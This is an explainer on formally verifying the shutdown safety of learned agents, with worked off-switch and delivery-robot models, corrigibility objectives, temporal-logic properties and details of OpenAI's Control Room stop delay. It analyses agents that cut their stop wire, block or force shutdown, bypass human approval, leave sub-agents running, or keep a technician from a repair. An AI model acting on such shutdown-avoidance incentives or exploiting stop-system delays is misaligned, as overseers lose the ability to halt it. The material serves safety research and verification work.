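# Formally verifying the safety of learned agents against a decision model

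## What is being verified, and against what

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely written requirement. Engineers have long applied it to circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. A learned agent, meaning one that acquired its behaviour from data or by trial and error, is harder to verify because nobody wrote down the rules by which it acts, and because whether an action is safe depends on what it does to the agent's surroundings. A proof of safety is therefore always relative to a decision model, which is a mathematical description of those surroundings: the situations the agent can meet, the actions open to it and their effects, what the agent and its overseer observe, and how the overseer can switch the agent off.

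### Agents, policies and objectives

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A thermostat's policy can be written in one line, but a learned agent's policy is often a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the policy scores well on an objective, the reward or utility function that the agent should maximise.

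Training is an imperfect search, so the policy it produces may fall well short of the best one for the objective. The objective may also differ from what its designers intended. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) lists both failures among the main reasons for concern about advanced systems. A verifier has to know at every step whether a claim concerns the objective or the policy, because evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

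Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts agents built on large language models with older automatic controllers, which execute a policy that a developer fixed in advance. The newer agents decide what to do at run time, using tools and acting in environments for which nobody supplied a complete model. This makes them harder to verify, because anyone who wants a proof about such an agent must first write the missing model.

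### The Markov decision process

The standard decision model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward r(s, a) is a number for each state and action. The objective is usually the expected sum of these rewards over time, often with later rewards scaled down by a constant factor per step.

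"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. If a delivery robot can disable its stop button, the state has to include whether the button is disabled, or the model cannot represent what happens when somebody presses it an hour later.

Fixing a policy turns the decision process into a random process with no choices left to make. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, the probability of moving from s to s′ is the sum over actions of π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a). Questions such as "how likely is the robot ever to enter a forbidden state?" then have definite numerical answers.

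In the partially observed form, the agent sees only an observation whose probability depends on the state. Its policy chooses actions based on the history of observations, or on a belief, which is a probability for each state given that history. This form matters for shutdown because an agent rarely knows for certain whether its overseer is about to press the button. It is also much harder to analyse, and over an unlimited horizon no algorithm can answer every question about it.

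### Checking every case

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a model has a given property. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, define the problem as deciding whether a formula is true at a given state of a finite structure. The formula is written in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, such as "in every future, the robot stays out of the forbidden states".

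To check a property of that kind, the checker first marks all the bad states. It then marks every state from which some action can lead to a marked state, and repeats this until a pass adds no new marks. If the starting state is unmarked, no sequence of actions and chance events of any length leads to a bad state. If it is marked, the checker can follow the marks forward and print a counterexample, which is a run that ends in a bad state. The number of passes cannot exceed the number of states, so a finite computation covers infinitely many possible runs.

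With probabilities, a number replaces the mark. Let x(s) be the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a bad state from s. It is 1 in a bad state, and everywhere else

x(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′),

with the sum running over next states s′. The checker computes the smallest solution, and x at the starting state is the worst case.

Verification takes more computation as the number of states grows. A system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states, so ten components with ten states each can produce ten billion. Clarke and colleagues call this growth, known as state explosion, the major problem of the field, and say plain enumeration can handle about a million states. Compressed representations and simplified models make it possible to verify much larger systems, but each detail in the decision model still adds computation.

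In the Aachen lecture slides *Introduction to Model Checking*, Katoen describes testing as exploring possible behaviours, whereas model checking goes systematically through all states. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without intervention, from which one might conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. A million miles is too few to support that conclusion with much confidence. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, a clean run of that length would still occur about 37 per cent of the time, and excluding that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes roughly three million clean miles. The inference also assumes that driving conditions stay the same, but other drivers may behave more aggressively once they are used to the vehicle. Test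 statistics are even less informative when people search for failures on purpose. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety precautions within a day.

Testing has one advantage over proof, because it runs the real system, such as the robot itself, while a model checker analyzes only a model of it.

### Certificates are conditional

A certificate consists of a proved statement that a safety property holds and the assumptions behind the proof. The decision model is the largest of those assumptions. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, describes formal verification as a 100 per cent guarantee "given specified assumptions". In the lecture *Quest for correctness*, Katoen likewise warns students that model-based verification is "only as good as the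 model of the system".

A certificate proves that a property holds if the world behaves as in the model. Suppose the certificate for the delivery robot assumes that every stop request arrives. If the radio link drops, the robot keeps driving, even though the theorem is still true. Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, the guaranteed probability falls to about 90 per cent over a hundred steps.

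They add that any safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is correct, but it only helps if somebody checks the beliefs.

### Three claims of different strength

**Every policy the model permits.** The strongest claim is that the property holds whatever the agent does. The verifier needs only the decision model and the property, not the agent's objective, network or training records. For a Markov decision process, the proof is the worst-case computation above. It still holds if the agent is retrained, given a new objective or even hostile, as long as the model stays accurate. Such a proof is useful wherever hardware or surrounding software can enforce the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware with a remotely operated kill switch.

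The claim that every possible policy is safe is usually false for an agent with a wide choice of actions. If the robot can disable its button, some policy does so, and the checker will return that policy as a counterexample. The engineer can then remove that action from the robot's options or accept a weaker claim.

A verifier can check **every optimal or near-optimal policy for a given objective**. The unsafe action remains available, and the verifier proves that it scores too low under the objective for any of these policies to take it. This is useful when nobody can remove the action, when the agent will go through many rounds of training, or when no trained policy exists yet.

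*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the model case. An agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent receives its ordinary utility if the button isn't pressed, and a fixed amount c for shutting down if it is. The paper proves that the objective favours giving up some utility to prevent the press when c is too low, and to cause it when c is too high.

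Suppose, for example, that ordinary work is worth 10 and the button has an even chance of being pressed, in which case the agent receives c. The expected utility of ordinary work is then 5 + c/2. The agent can also block the button or make sure that somebody presses it, but either manipulation lowers the value of its work to 9. Blocking yields 9, which is better than ordinary work when c is below 8. Forcing a press yields c, which is better than ordinary work when c is above 10. At c = 9, ordinary work yields 9.5 and each manipulation yields 9, so the safe choice is better by 0.5. Soares and colleagues suggest setting c to the most utility available without a press, which here is 10. Forcing a press then yields exactly as much as ordinary work. The objective gives the agent no incentive to force a press, but some optimal policies still do.

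The verifier needs the objective in exactly the form that the agent maximises, a proof that manipulation scores worse than the best option by some margin, and a bound on the planning error, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. With a margin of 0.5 and a planning error of 0.05, the agent can choose a manipulation at most one time in ten, because each such choice lowers its score by at least 0.5. Without a bound on planning error, the theorem applies only to an agent that maximises the objective perfectly.

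The narrowest claim is that the property holds in the decision model when the agent follows **one trained policy**, meaning a network with fixed weights. The verifier needs those weights, any code that filters or changes the agent's actions, and a method for bounding the network's outputs over whole regions of inputs instead of single test points. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system. The claim is useful just before deployment, for a version that will not change. Any update to the weights voids it, so an agent that keeps learning in use needs a new check after each change. Large networks are also hard to verify. In 2025, Song and colleagues judged that existing methods could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

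A proof about every policy covers the trained one, while a proof about the objective does so only through the bound on planning error. Successfully checking the trained policy doesn't show that the objective is good, because a policy can be safe by luck under a bad objective, and the next training run may produce an unsafe one.

### Where the methods come from

Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France independently developed model checking in 1981. At the time, people usually proved programs correct by hand. Clarke's *The Birth of Model Checking* quotes the 1981 paper's argument that this work was tedious and, for finite-state systems, unnecessary, because a machine could do the check. In 1994 Hansson and Jonsson published a temporal logic with probabilities, which can express the requirement that a failure be rarer than a stated bound. The 2015 corrigibility paper posed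 shutdown as a precise question about utility functions and left it open. The 2024 "guaranteed safe AI" proposal combined a world model, a safety specification and a verifier into a general programme for AI. The verifier produces a certificate relating an AI system to the world model and the specification.

### Proofs are getting cheap

For most of this history, writing the proof took the most work. AI systems now write very large proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. These proofs are formal in the sense used by Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, meaning that they are exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes, in 17 million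 lines of Lean. Volunteers certified it within a day. Proof checkers are improving too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how AI models became good at finding bugs in them, which led Breitner to build a checker that is itself proved correct.

When proofs become easier to produce, more of the burden falls on the requirement and the model, which no proof checker can supply, although state explosion and large networks still demand heavy computation. The first of the four checks in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) was that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. The volunteers could rely on a definition that experts had already vetted, but often no such definition exists. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that about 38 of 290 recent OpenAI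 results with Lean code come with files that do not state the paper's main theorem. The post also includes a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows the variables to be zero.

An error that makes a formal statement false is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. In safety work, the dangerous error is writing a requirement that is true and provable but too weak. For example, a robot that disables its button before a stop request still satisfies the requirement "The robot never disables its button after a stop request." Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, a decision model also has to match a particular building, robot and overseer, and only observation can show whether it does.

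The verifier therefore starts by writing the decision model and stating the requirement as a safety property of it. The verifier then proves that the objective makes safe behaviour optimal, with a known margin, and checks the trained policy. After that, the verifier allows for error in transition probabilities estimated from data, considers what the model leaves out, and issues a certificate that lists its assumptions.

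## Writing down the decision model

Before starting a proof, a verifier must write down the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the overseer's behaviour, what the agent and the overseer each observe, how shutdown works, and the number of steps the proof covers (the horizon). If the claim concerns optimal policies, the verifier must also write down the objective. If any of these is vague, the proof can be correct but worthless. This is easiest to see in an example small enough to work out by hand.

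### The delivery robot

A robot has one parcel to deliver, and its overseer can stop it with a button. The robot starts in the state "live", where the button works, and has three actions there. It can go, and then it either delivers the parcel, with probability 0.8, or receives a stop request and shuts down, with probability 0.2. It can cut the button's wire, which carries a penalty of 1 and leads to the state "cut". Or it can press its own button and shut down at once.

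In the state "cut" the robot can only go. Stop requests still come with probability 0.2 but have no effect. If the robot delivers the parcel despite a stop request, the model records the trip as "ignored". A delivery has reward 10 whether or not a stop request was ignored, and being off has reward 0.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| live | go | delivered | 0.8 | 10 |
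| live | go | off | 0.2 | 0 |
| live | cut the wire | cut | 1 | −1 |
| live | press own button | off | 1 | 0 |
| cut | go | delivered | 0.8 | 10 |
| cut | go | ignored | 0.2 | 10 |

"Delivered", "ignored" and "off" are final states, so each leads back to itself with probability 1 and gives no further reward. From "live", going has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and pressing the button has an expected reward of 0. Cutting the wire and then going gives −1 + 10 = 9, so a robot that maximises this objective cuts the wire.

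The highest chance of ending in "ignored" under any policy is 0.2 when starting from "cut". It is also 0.2 when starting from "live", because the robot can move to "cut" with certainty. The claim that no policy ever ignores a stop request is therefore false, and the checker gives a two-action counterexample in which the robot cuts the wire and then goes.

### States

A state has to contain everything that affects what happens next and everything that the safety property mentions. Modellers can easily miss the second part because the dynamics often work without it. For example, the states "delivered" and "ignored" give the same reward, and nothing happens after either, so someone trying to keep the model small would merge them. The merged model would still give the right value for every action, but it would not record the stop request, so nobody could use it to state that the robot obeys stop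 requests.

Merging "live" and "cut" would create a state with no single correct probability of shutting down, because going from "live" can end in "off" and going from "cut" cannot. An overlooked variable is worse, because no check inside the model can reveal that it is missing.

### Actions

The list of actions has to cover everything the agent can do, including unwanted actions. If the delivery robot's list held only "go" and "press own button", the robot would obey every stop request under every policy. A proof of this would be sound for a robot that cannot reach the wire, but it would prove nothing about a robot with a gripper.

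*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sorts a robot's actions into those that prevent the human from switching it off, those that leave the human able to do so, and those by which the robot switches itself off. A modeller can use these groups to check a draft list of actions. If one group is empty, the modeller should be able to give a physical reason.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the robot has explicit moves called BLOCK and CAUSE, which set the shutdown instruction to "no" and "yes" respectively. A robot can also cause a shutdown without pressing the button itself. For example, a delivery robot could drive so alarmingly that the overseer presses it, but a model in which "go" is the only way to drive cannot represent this.

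For a software agent, a single action in the model, such as "run a command", may stand for millions of acts. The verifier can confine the commands to a sandbox and write the sandbox's limits into the model's transitions. Without a sandbox, the cautious approach is to assume that any command may lead to any state that some command could reach. This overestimates what most commands can do, so it often makes the safety property unprovable.

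### Transitions

For each state and each action available in it, the modeller must specify a probability for each next state, and these must sum to 1. "The stop request usually gets through" has to be replaced with a number, such as 0.99, or a range, such as 0.95 to 1, provided the proof covers the whole range. Where nobody knows the probability, the modeller can let an imaginary opponent choose the outcome and prove that the property holds even for the worst choice. Probabilities estimated from data contain errors, which the proof must later account for.

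The modeller also has to decide how much time one step covers. In the delivery robot's model, one step is a whole trip, so the model does not distinguish a stop request made at the depot from one made on the customer's doorstep. That is fine if the robot stops at once in both cases, but if it needs time to stop, the step is too long.

### The overseer's behaviour

The model represents the delivery robot's overseer as a fixed 0.2 probability of a stop request on each trip, regardless of what the robot is carrying or has done. This simplification determines the result, even though it looks harmless.

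The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, announce the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. The robot's objective is the human's own utility, so both receive the same payoff:

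| Robot | Human switches it off | Human lets it act |
|---|---|---|
| waits | 0 | U |
| acts at once | U | U |
| switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 2 = 6. A rational human stops the action exactly when it is harmful, so waiting has an expected value of 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human the robot never loses by waiting, and strictly gains whenever it believes the action could be either good or bad.

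Suppose a chance event replaces the human and lets the action go ahead with a fixed probability p regardless of U. Waiting is then worth p times the expected value of U, which can never exceed the value of the better option, acting at once or switching off. The delivery robot is in this position, because a stop request carries no information about what the delivery is worth. If the overseer instead stops only harmful trips, an "ignored" delivery is worth −10, while every probability in the table stays the same. Cutting the wire is now worth −1 + 8 − 2 = 5 and going is still worth 8, so the best policy leaves the wire alone. The verifier therefore has to write down what the overseer's decisions depend on as well as how often she intervenes.

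Some stop requests have nothing to do with the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose utility does not depend on what the robot is helping with. During a fire drill, for example, someone may stop every robot in the building, whatever they think of the parcel. A model that treats every stop as evidence about the task is wrong in these cases, and any argument for waiting that relies on this evidence also fails.

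The value of waiting also depends on how reliably the human judges. In the example with payoffs of 10 and −10, suppose she judges correctly with probability q. Waiting is then worth 8q − 2(1 − q) = 10q − 2, which exceeds the 6 from acting at once only if q is above 0.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula in which errors become rarer as the stakes rise. The human lets an action with payoff U go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). When β is near 0 she hardly ever errs, and when β is very large her choice is close to random. In this example, the robot stops waiting once β passes about 7.2. They illustrate the problem with a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger an off switch.

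A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human, so it should wait for her only if she never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns the human's preferences from her messages. When the human is fallible, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

"The robot is unsure what people want" is still too vague to verify. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, make it exact with a standard device from game theory. Before play starts, Nature draws U from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the human sees the draw. This turns the robot's uncertainty into a probability distribution over a hidden state variable. But if the trained robot's beliefs differ from the distribution in the model, the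 proof does not apply to that robot.

The model must also specify when the overseer can intervene. In the off-switch game, the human can intervene only if the robot chooses to wait, which suits a system that asks permission. The delivery robot's overseer, however, can interrupt a trip already under way, and proving that an agent always asks first does not establish that it stops when interrupted.

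### What the agent and the overseer observe

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the original game's assumption that the human knows everything relevant. Nature draws a state S, and the human and an AI assistant each receive an observation that depends on S. Play then proceeds as in the original game, with the assistant acting, waiting or switching itself off. Both receive u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it does not. The verifier must now also specify the joint probability of the two observations in each state. Separate lists of what each side sees are not enough, because the analysis depends on how much one side's observation reveals about the other's.

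Always waiting is an optimal policy if the assistant's observation adds nothing to the human's, and never waiting is optimal if the human's observation adds nothing to the assistant's. Garber and colleagues show by example that, between these extremes, informing the human better does not always make the assistant more willing to wait.

In the example, an assistant has some code for deleting files on a human's computer. The computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the code is of type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely. The assistant sees the type of the code but not the version. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it pays 0:

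| Version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the leading digit of the version, and that the assistant always waits. On a version 1 machine, the possible payoffs are 1, −5, −2 and 3, which sum to −3, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she agrees and gains 3 with either type of code. The average over the six combinations of version and code type is 6/6 = 1. The best alternative, running type A code without asking and waiting only with type B, averages 5/6, which is 1/6 less than always waiting.

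If she can see the full version number and the assistant still always waits, she refuses on 1.0, where the payoffs sum to −4, and agrees on 1.1, where they sum to 1, and on 2.0. The average payoff rises to 7/6. But the assistant now does better by running type A code without asking and waiting only on type B. Type A code yields 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 in total. With type B, she refuses on 1.0 and gains 3 on each of the other versions, for a total of 6. The average is 8/6, or 4/3, which is 1/6 more than always waiting achieves, and no other pair of policies matches it. An assistant that maximises the shared payoff therefore bypasses the human half the time.

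This happens because she cannot see the code's type. When she knew only the first digit of the version number, she refused on every version 1 machine, which happened to protect 1.1 machines from type A code. Now that she knows the full number, she agrees on 1.1 machines, because type B gains more there than type A loses, and refuses on 1.0 machines, where type A would have been useful. Her decisions are now better on average but worse for type A code. Waiting with type A used to yield 3 in total and now yields 1, while running it at once yields 2.

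Garber and colleagues show that the effect persists even if the human infers nothing from the fact that the assistant asked.

If the assistant tells her the type of the code, she can refuse in exactly the two combinations with negative payoffs. The average then rises to 10/6, and always waiting is optimal. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal whenever the assistant can transmit its whole observation. For narrower channels, they construct games in which adding a single possible message changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting.

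Giving the overseer a new dashboard or camera changes the decision model, so the verifier has to redo the proof. These results assume one round of play, a human who is rational given what she sees, no penalty for asking, and rules that both sides know. Even under these simple conditions, finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large instance.

The delivery robot sees whether its button is live or cut but does not know whether a stop request is coming. The overseer needs no observations because she requests stops at a fixed rate regardless of what she sees. This is a strong assumption, since a real overseer who saw the robot cut the wire would surely intervene.

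### Shutdown mechanics

To represent shutdown, the model's state needs a variable that records whether the agent is on or off. States in which the agent is off must be absorbing, meaning that no action or chance event within the model turns it back on. If the overseer can restart the agent, the modeller can begin a new run or add an explicit restart that only the overseer controls.

It is easy to get this wrong in a way that no proof exposes. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds an objective from ranked terms, one of which is there to protect the off switch. The setting is the partially observed off-switch game. Let f(S, m, h) be the state that follows S when the assistant makes move m and the human replies h, with a dash where she makes no reply. The paper's 2025 text defines the off states as wherever a stop sequence leads:

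Off = { f(S, off, –), f(S, wait, off) : S any state }

Works(S) = 1 if f(S, wait, off) is in Off, and 0 otherwise.

Off is defined to contain f(S, wait, off) for every S, so the condition in the second line always holds. This makes "the button works" true in every state, including one in which the assistant has smashed the button. The protective term is minus the absolute difference between the expected values of Works before and after the assistant's move, so it always equals −|1 − 1| = 0.

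In the delivery robot example, a stop request in state "cut" leads to "ignored", where the robot has just delivered its parcel against orders. The 2025 definition mistakenly counts "ignored" as an off state because a stop request led there.

One conclusion of Nayebi's main theorem is that switch access is preserved, expressed as the term meant to guard the switch being zero. Under the 2025 definition, that term was zero for every policy, including one that destroys the switch, so it had no effect. A proof checker would still have accepted the conclusion. The assistant did have a reason to wait, because a different term rewards waiting directly.

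In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi splits the state into the environment E and an on/off variable for the agent:

Off = { (E, off) : E any environment state }

f((E, off), m, h) = (E′, off) for every m and h.

The formula for Works is unchanged, but Off no longer depends on where stop sequences lead, so the formula can now be false. A stop request leaves the robot on in "cut", so Works("cut") is 0, but turns it off in "live", so Works("live") is 1. Cutting the wire now changes the protective term from 0 to −1. The second line ensures that once the robot is off it stays off, while the rest of the world can still change.

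The new definition allows Works to be false, but the modeller still has to include a case where it is. If f sends every stop request to an off state, as it does in Garber and colleagues' game, Works is 1 everywhere again. An easy precaution is to use the model checker to find, for each condition in the model, one reachable state where it holds and one where it fails, a test the 2025 definition would have failed.

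#### The do-nothing baseline

The protective term compares the result of the agent's move with the result of doing nothing, so the model has to define doing nothing. In the 2025 text, doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it was, so the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause. Suppose the radio link that carries stop requests has a 0.3 chance of failing by itself in the next step. The expected value of Works then drops from 1 to 0.7, and the agent incurs a penalty of 0.3 for a move that had nothing to do with the link.

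A worse case is a broken button that a technician is about to repair. The repair would raise Works from 0 to 1, and because the protective term uses an absolute difference, this improvement also counts as a change. An agent measured against a frozen world would avoid the penalty by keeping the technician away. This problem could not arise while Works was always 1, so correcting only the definition of the off states would have exposed a new fault.

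The 2026 version replaces the frozen world with passive dynamics, the probabilities of how the environment and the people in it change over one step when the agent does nothing. Under this baseline, the failing link has an expected value of 0.7 with or without the agent's move, so the penalty is zero. Turning the technician away now incurs the full penalty of 1. Someone has to supply these probabilities, and Nayebi suggests that monitors kept separate from the agent could estimate them. The modeller also has to specify what doing nothing means physically, because a delivery robot whose software does nothing while its motors are running may roll into the road.

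#### Delay

In the delivery robot's model, a stop request takes effect immediately, but real systems take time to stop an agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping AI models in the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An agent that acts once a second can take up to 35 more actions in that time.

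According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring software sends a job's identifier to the central system, and the job's next request to run the model is then refused. A cache in the step that authorises these requests delays the refusal. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and aims to make stopping immediate.

To represent the delay, the modeller adds a countdown to the state, with one value for "no request" and one for each of the 35 remaining seconds. Every state in which the agent is on becomes as many as 36 states. Since 35 seconds is an upper limit, the decision model should let the halt take effect at any moment before it and use the worst case as the result. The countdown has to start at the decision to intervene, because the 35 seconds don't include the time that people or monitors need to notice a problem. Halting the agent's output does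 not necessarily halt a program that the agent has already started.

If stop requests are delayed, an obedient robot can look disobedient. A robot that is ten seconds from the customer's door when someone sends a stop request may complete the delivery with its wire intact. The model therefore needs to record requests the robot ignored separately from those that had not yet reached it.

The decision model also specifies what happens when the stop system itself breaks. The delivery robot keeps driving after it cuts the wire. OpenAI's system refuses all requests by default if it fails or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, 凤凰网 reports. If the delivery robot had a button of this kind, cutting the wire would shut it down, and cutting would be worth −1 against 8 for going. Changing one line in the transition table thus removes the incentive to cut the wire without changing the objective.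 The running example keeps the ordinary button because otherwise there would be little left to prove.

#### Sub-agents and gradual loss of control

If an agent can start other agents, the decision model must specify which of them have to be off after a shutdown. Nayebi's multi-round game includes a "spawn" action, and its state lists every active sub-agent with the code, network weights or prompt that determines its behaviour. Each sub-agent must also respect shutdown.

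In this game, however, a shutdown leads to a state in which nothing changes any more, including the sub-agents. The model therefore can't represent a sub-agent that keeps running after its parent shuts down, though this is common in computing. A safer model gives each agent its own on/off variable, counts the system as off only when every agent is off, and lets agents that are still on continue to act. This increases the number of states. Ten agents have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on/off combinations, before counting any other variables.

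Oversight can also weaken bit by bit. For this Nayebi adds a control meter L between 0 and 1, where higher values mean less human control. After each action it becomes

L′ = min(1, L + η(a) + ξ),

where η(a) is a risk that the designer assigns to action a and ξ is random noise that averages zero. The risks are never negative, so apart from noise the meter only goes up. The model has no way for an overseer to win back control, short of shutdown. The values of η are also the designer's judgements, and a bound on L means only as much as they do.

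### The horizon

The horizon is the number of steps over which the property must hold and over which the objective adds up rewards. For the delivery robot, the horizon is one delivery, and the objective does not discount later rewards. Both choices affect the result.

If the robot has ten parcels to deliver instead of one, and a stop request keeps it off for the rest of the day, the advantage of cutting the wire grows from 1 to about 63. With the wire intact, the robot completes its k-th delivery with probability 0.8ᵏ, so its expected total is about 35.7. If it cuts the wire first, it earns 100 − 1 = 99. An adjustment to the objective that is just large enough to offset the advantage for one delivery would therefore be far too small for ten. A robot with a cut wire also ignores at least one stop request during the day with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

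Discounting has the opposite effect, because cutting the wire takes one step and so delays the delivery by one step. If each step multiplies later rewards by γ, cutting is worth −1 + 10γ, while going is still worth 8. The two are equal at γ = 0.9. Below that, the robot leaves the wire alone only because it discounts the later delivery. A specification that says "future rewards are discounted" without giving γ does not determine whether the robot cuts the wire.

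The marking procedure works with an unlimited horizon when the model is finite and the checker knows the current state. For agents and environments that can be arbitrary computer programs, Nayebi proves that no algorithm can always decide whether an agent will ever violate the shutdown requirements. The question becomes decidable if the number of steps is fixed, and the verifier should then choose at least as many steps as the agent will run between checks. A proof that covers only one delivery does not rule out the robot cutting a wire today so that it can ignore a stop request tomorrow.

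## Stating the safety requirement as a formal property

Once the decision model exists, the verifier has to define "safe" as a property that the model either satisfies or doesn't. "The robot should respect its stop button" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether the robot may press the button itself, or whether ignoring one request in a thousand trips is acceptable. Researchers have answered such questions in incompatible ways, so a certificate of "safe shutdown" means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

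### Temporal logic

A formula in temporal logic is true or false of a path, which is one complete run through the states of the model. It combines labels on states with a few operators for time. With the delivery robot's state names as labels, and ¬ standing for "not", the main operators work like this:

| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| F ignored | At some point the robot is in "ignored". |
| G ¬ignored | At every point the robot is outside "ignored". |
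| X cut | In the next state the robot is in "cut". |
| ¬cut U off | At some point the robot is off, and until then it stays out of "cut". |
| ¬cut W off | The robot stays out of "cut" until it is off, or for ever if it is never off. |
| F≤2 ignored | Within two steps the robot is in "ignored". |

F formulas express reachability, and G formulas express invariants. Every invariant is equivalent to the negation of a reachability property. For example, a robot always stays outside "ignored" exactly when it never reaches "ignored".

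To get from single paths to probabilities, the verifier wraps a path formula in the P operator. PRISM's *The P operator*, a manual page for a widely used probabilistic model checker, gives its meaning. The requirement for the delivery robot could be

P≤0.01 [ F ignored ]

or, in words, "the probability of ever reaching ignored is at most 0.01". In a Markov decision process that probability depends on the policy, and PRISM counts the formula as true only if the bound holds under all of them. An "at most" bound therefore holds exactly when the maximum over policies meets it, and an "at least" bound when the minimum does.

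There are infinitely many policies, since a policy may use memory or chance. But for an unbounded formula like this one, there is always a memoryless policy that attains the maximum, according to PRISM's tutorial slides. For the delivery robot, that policy is to cut the wire and then go. The maximum is 0.2, twenty times the allowed probability, so the formula is false. PRISM computes this maximum for the query Pmax=? [ F ignored ] and can also generate the policy that attains it.

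A small change to a formula can greatly alter its meaning. P≥1 [ ¬cut W off ] sensibly requires that the robot never cut its wire while it is on. With U in place of W, the formula would also require every run to end in a shutdown, so a robot that delivers its parcel without ever shutting down would violate it.

The threshold also needs care, because the probability of reaching "ignored" depends on how often the overseer asks for a stop as well as on what the robot does. A robot that cuts its wire on one trip in twenty reaches "ignored" with probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which the requirement allows. If the overseer asked for a stop on only one trip in a hundred, the robot could cut the wire every time and still comply. To constrain the robot's conduct, a verifier should limit the share of requests that the robot ignores. This share is 1 for a robot that always cuts the wire, however rare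 the requests are.

Temporal formulas of this kind describe states, so a requirement about an action is awkward to express. PRISM's advice is to add a small component to the model that changes state when the action occurs. Cutting the wire is already recorded in the state, but pressing the robot's own button isn't, because it leads to the same "off" state as a request from the overseer. Unless the modeller splits "off" into two states, no formula about a single run can distinguish a robot that obeyed the overseer from one that switched itself off.

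Deadlines also have to come from the model or the formula. In a model that labels stop requests, G (request ⇒ F off) means that whenever there is a stop request, the robot is eventually off, so a robot that drives for another week before turning off satisfies it. If the state includes a countdown from the request, the verifier can instead check that the robot is off whenever the countdown reaches zero.

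### From behaviour to objective

Since some policy always cuts the wire, the verifier of the delivery robot needs a weaker claim, one about the policies that the objective favours:

for every policy π that maximises expected total reward, P(F ignored under π) ≤ 0.01.

In words, every optimal policy for this reward satisfies the property. This claim is false for the robot because cutting the wire is worth 9 and going is worth 8, so its only optimal policy is to cut. If the penalty for cutting were 3 instead of 1, cutting would be worth 7, going would be the only optimal policy, and the claim would be true. The maximum over all policies would still be 0.2.

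The word "every" matters when policies tie. With a penalty of exactly 2, cutting and going are both worth 8, so some optimal policy satisfies the property but not every optimal policy does, and training could produce either one. Nayebi's main theorem gives the stronger guarantee, with conclusions that hold for every optimal policy of the assistant.

The P operator cannot refer to optimal policies, but an ordinary model checker can still be used to check them. With a fixed horizon or discounted rewards, the verifier computes the optimal actions in each state, deletes the others, and checks the original formula on the remaining model. When the penalty is 3, "go" is the only action left in "live", so the state "cut" becomes unreachable and the maximum probability of reaching "ignored" falls to 0.

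### Five criteria for a utility function

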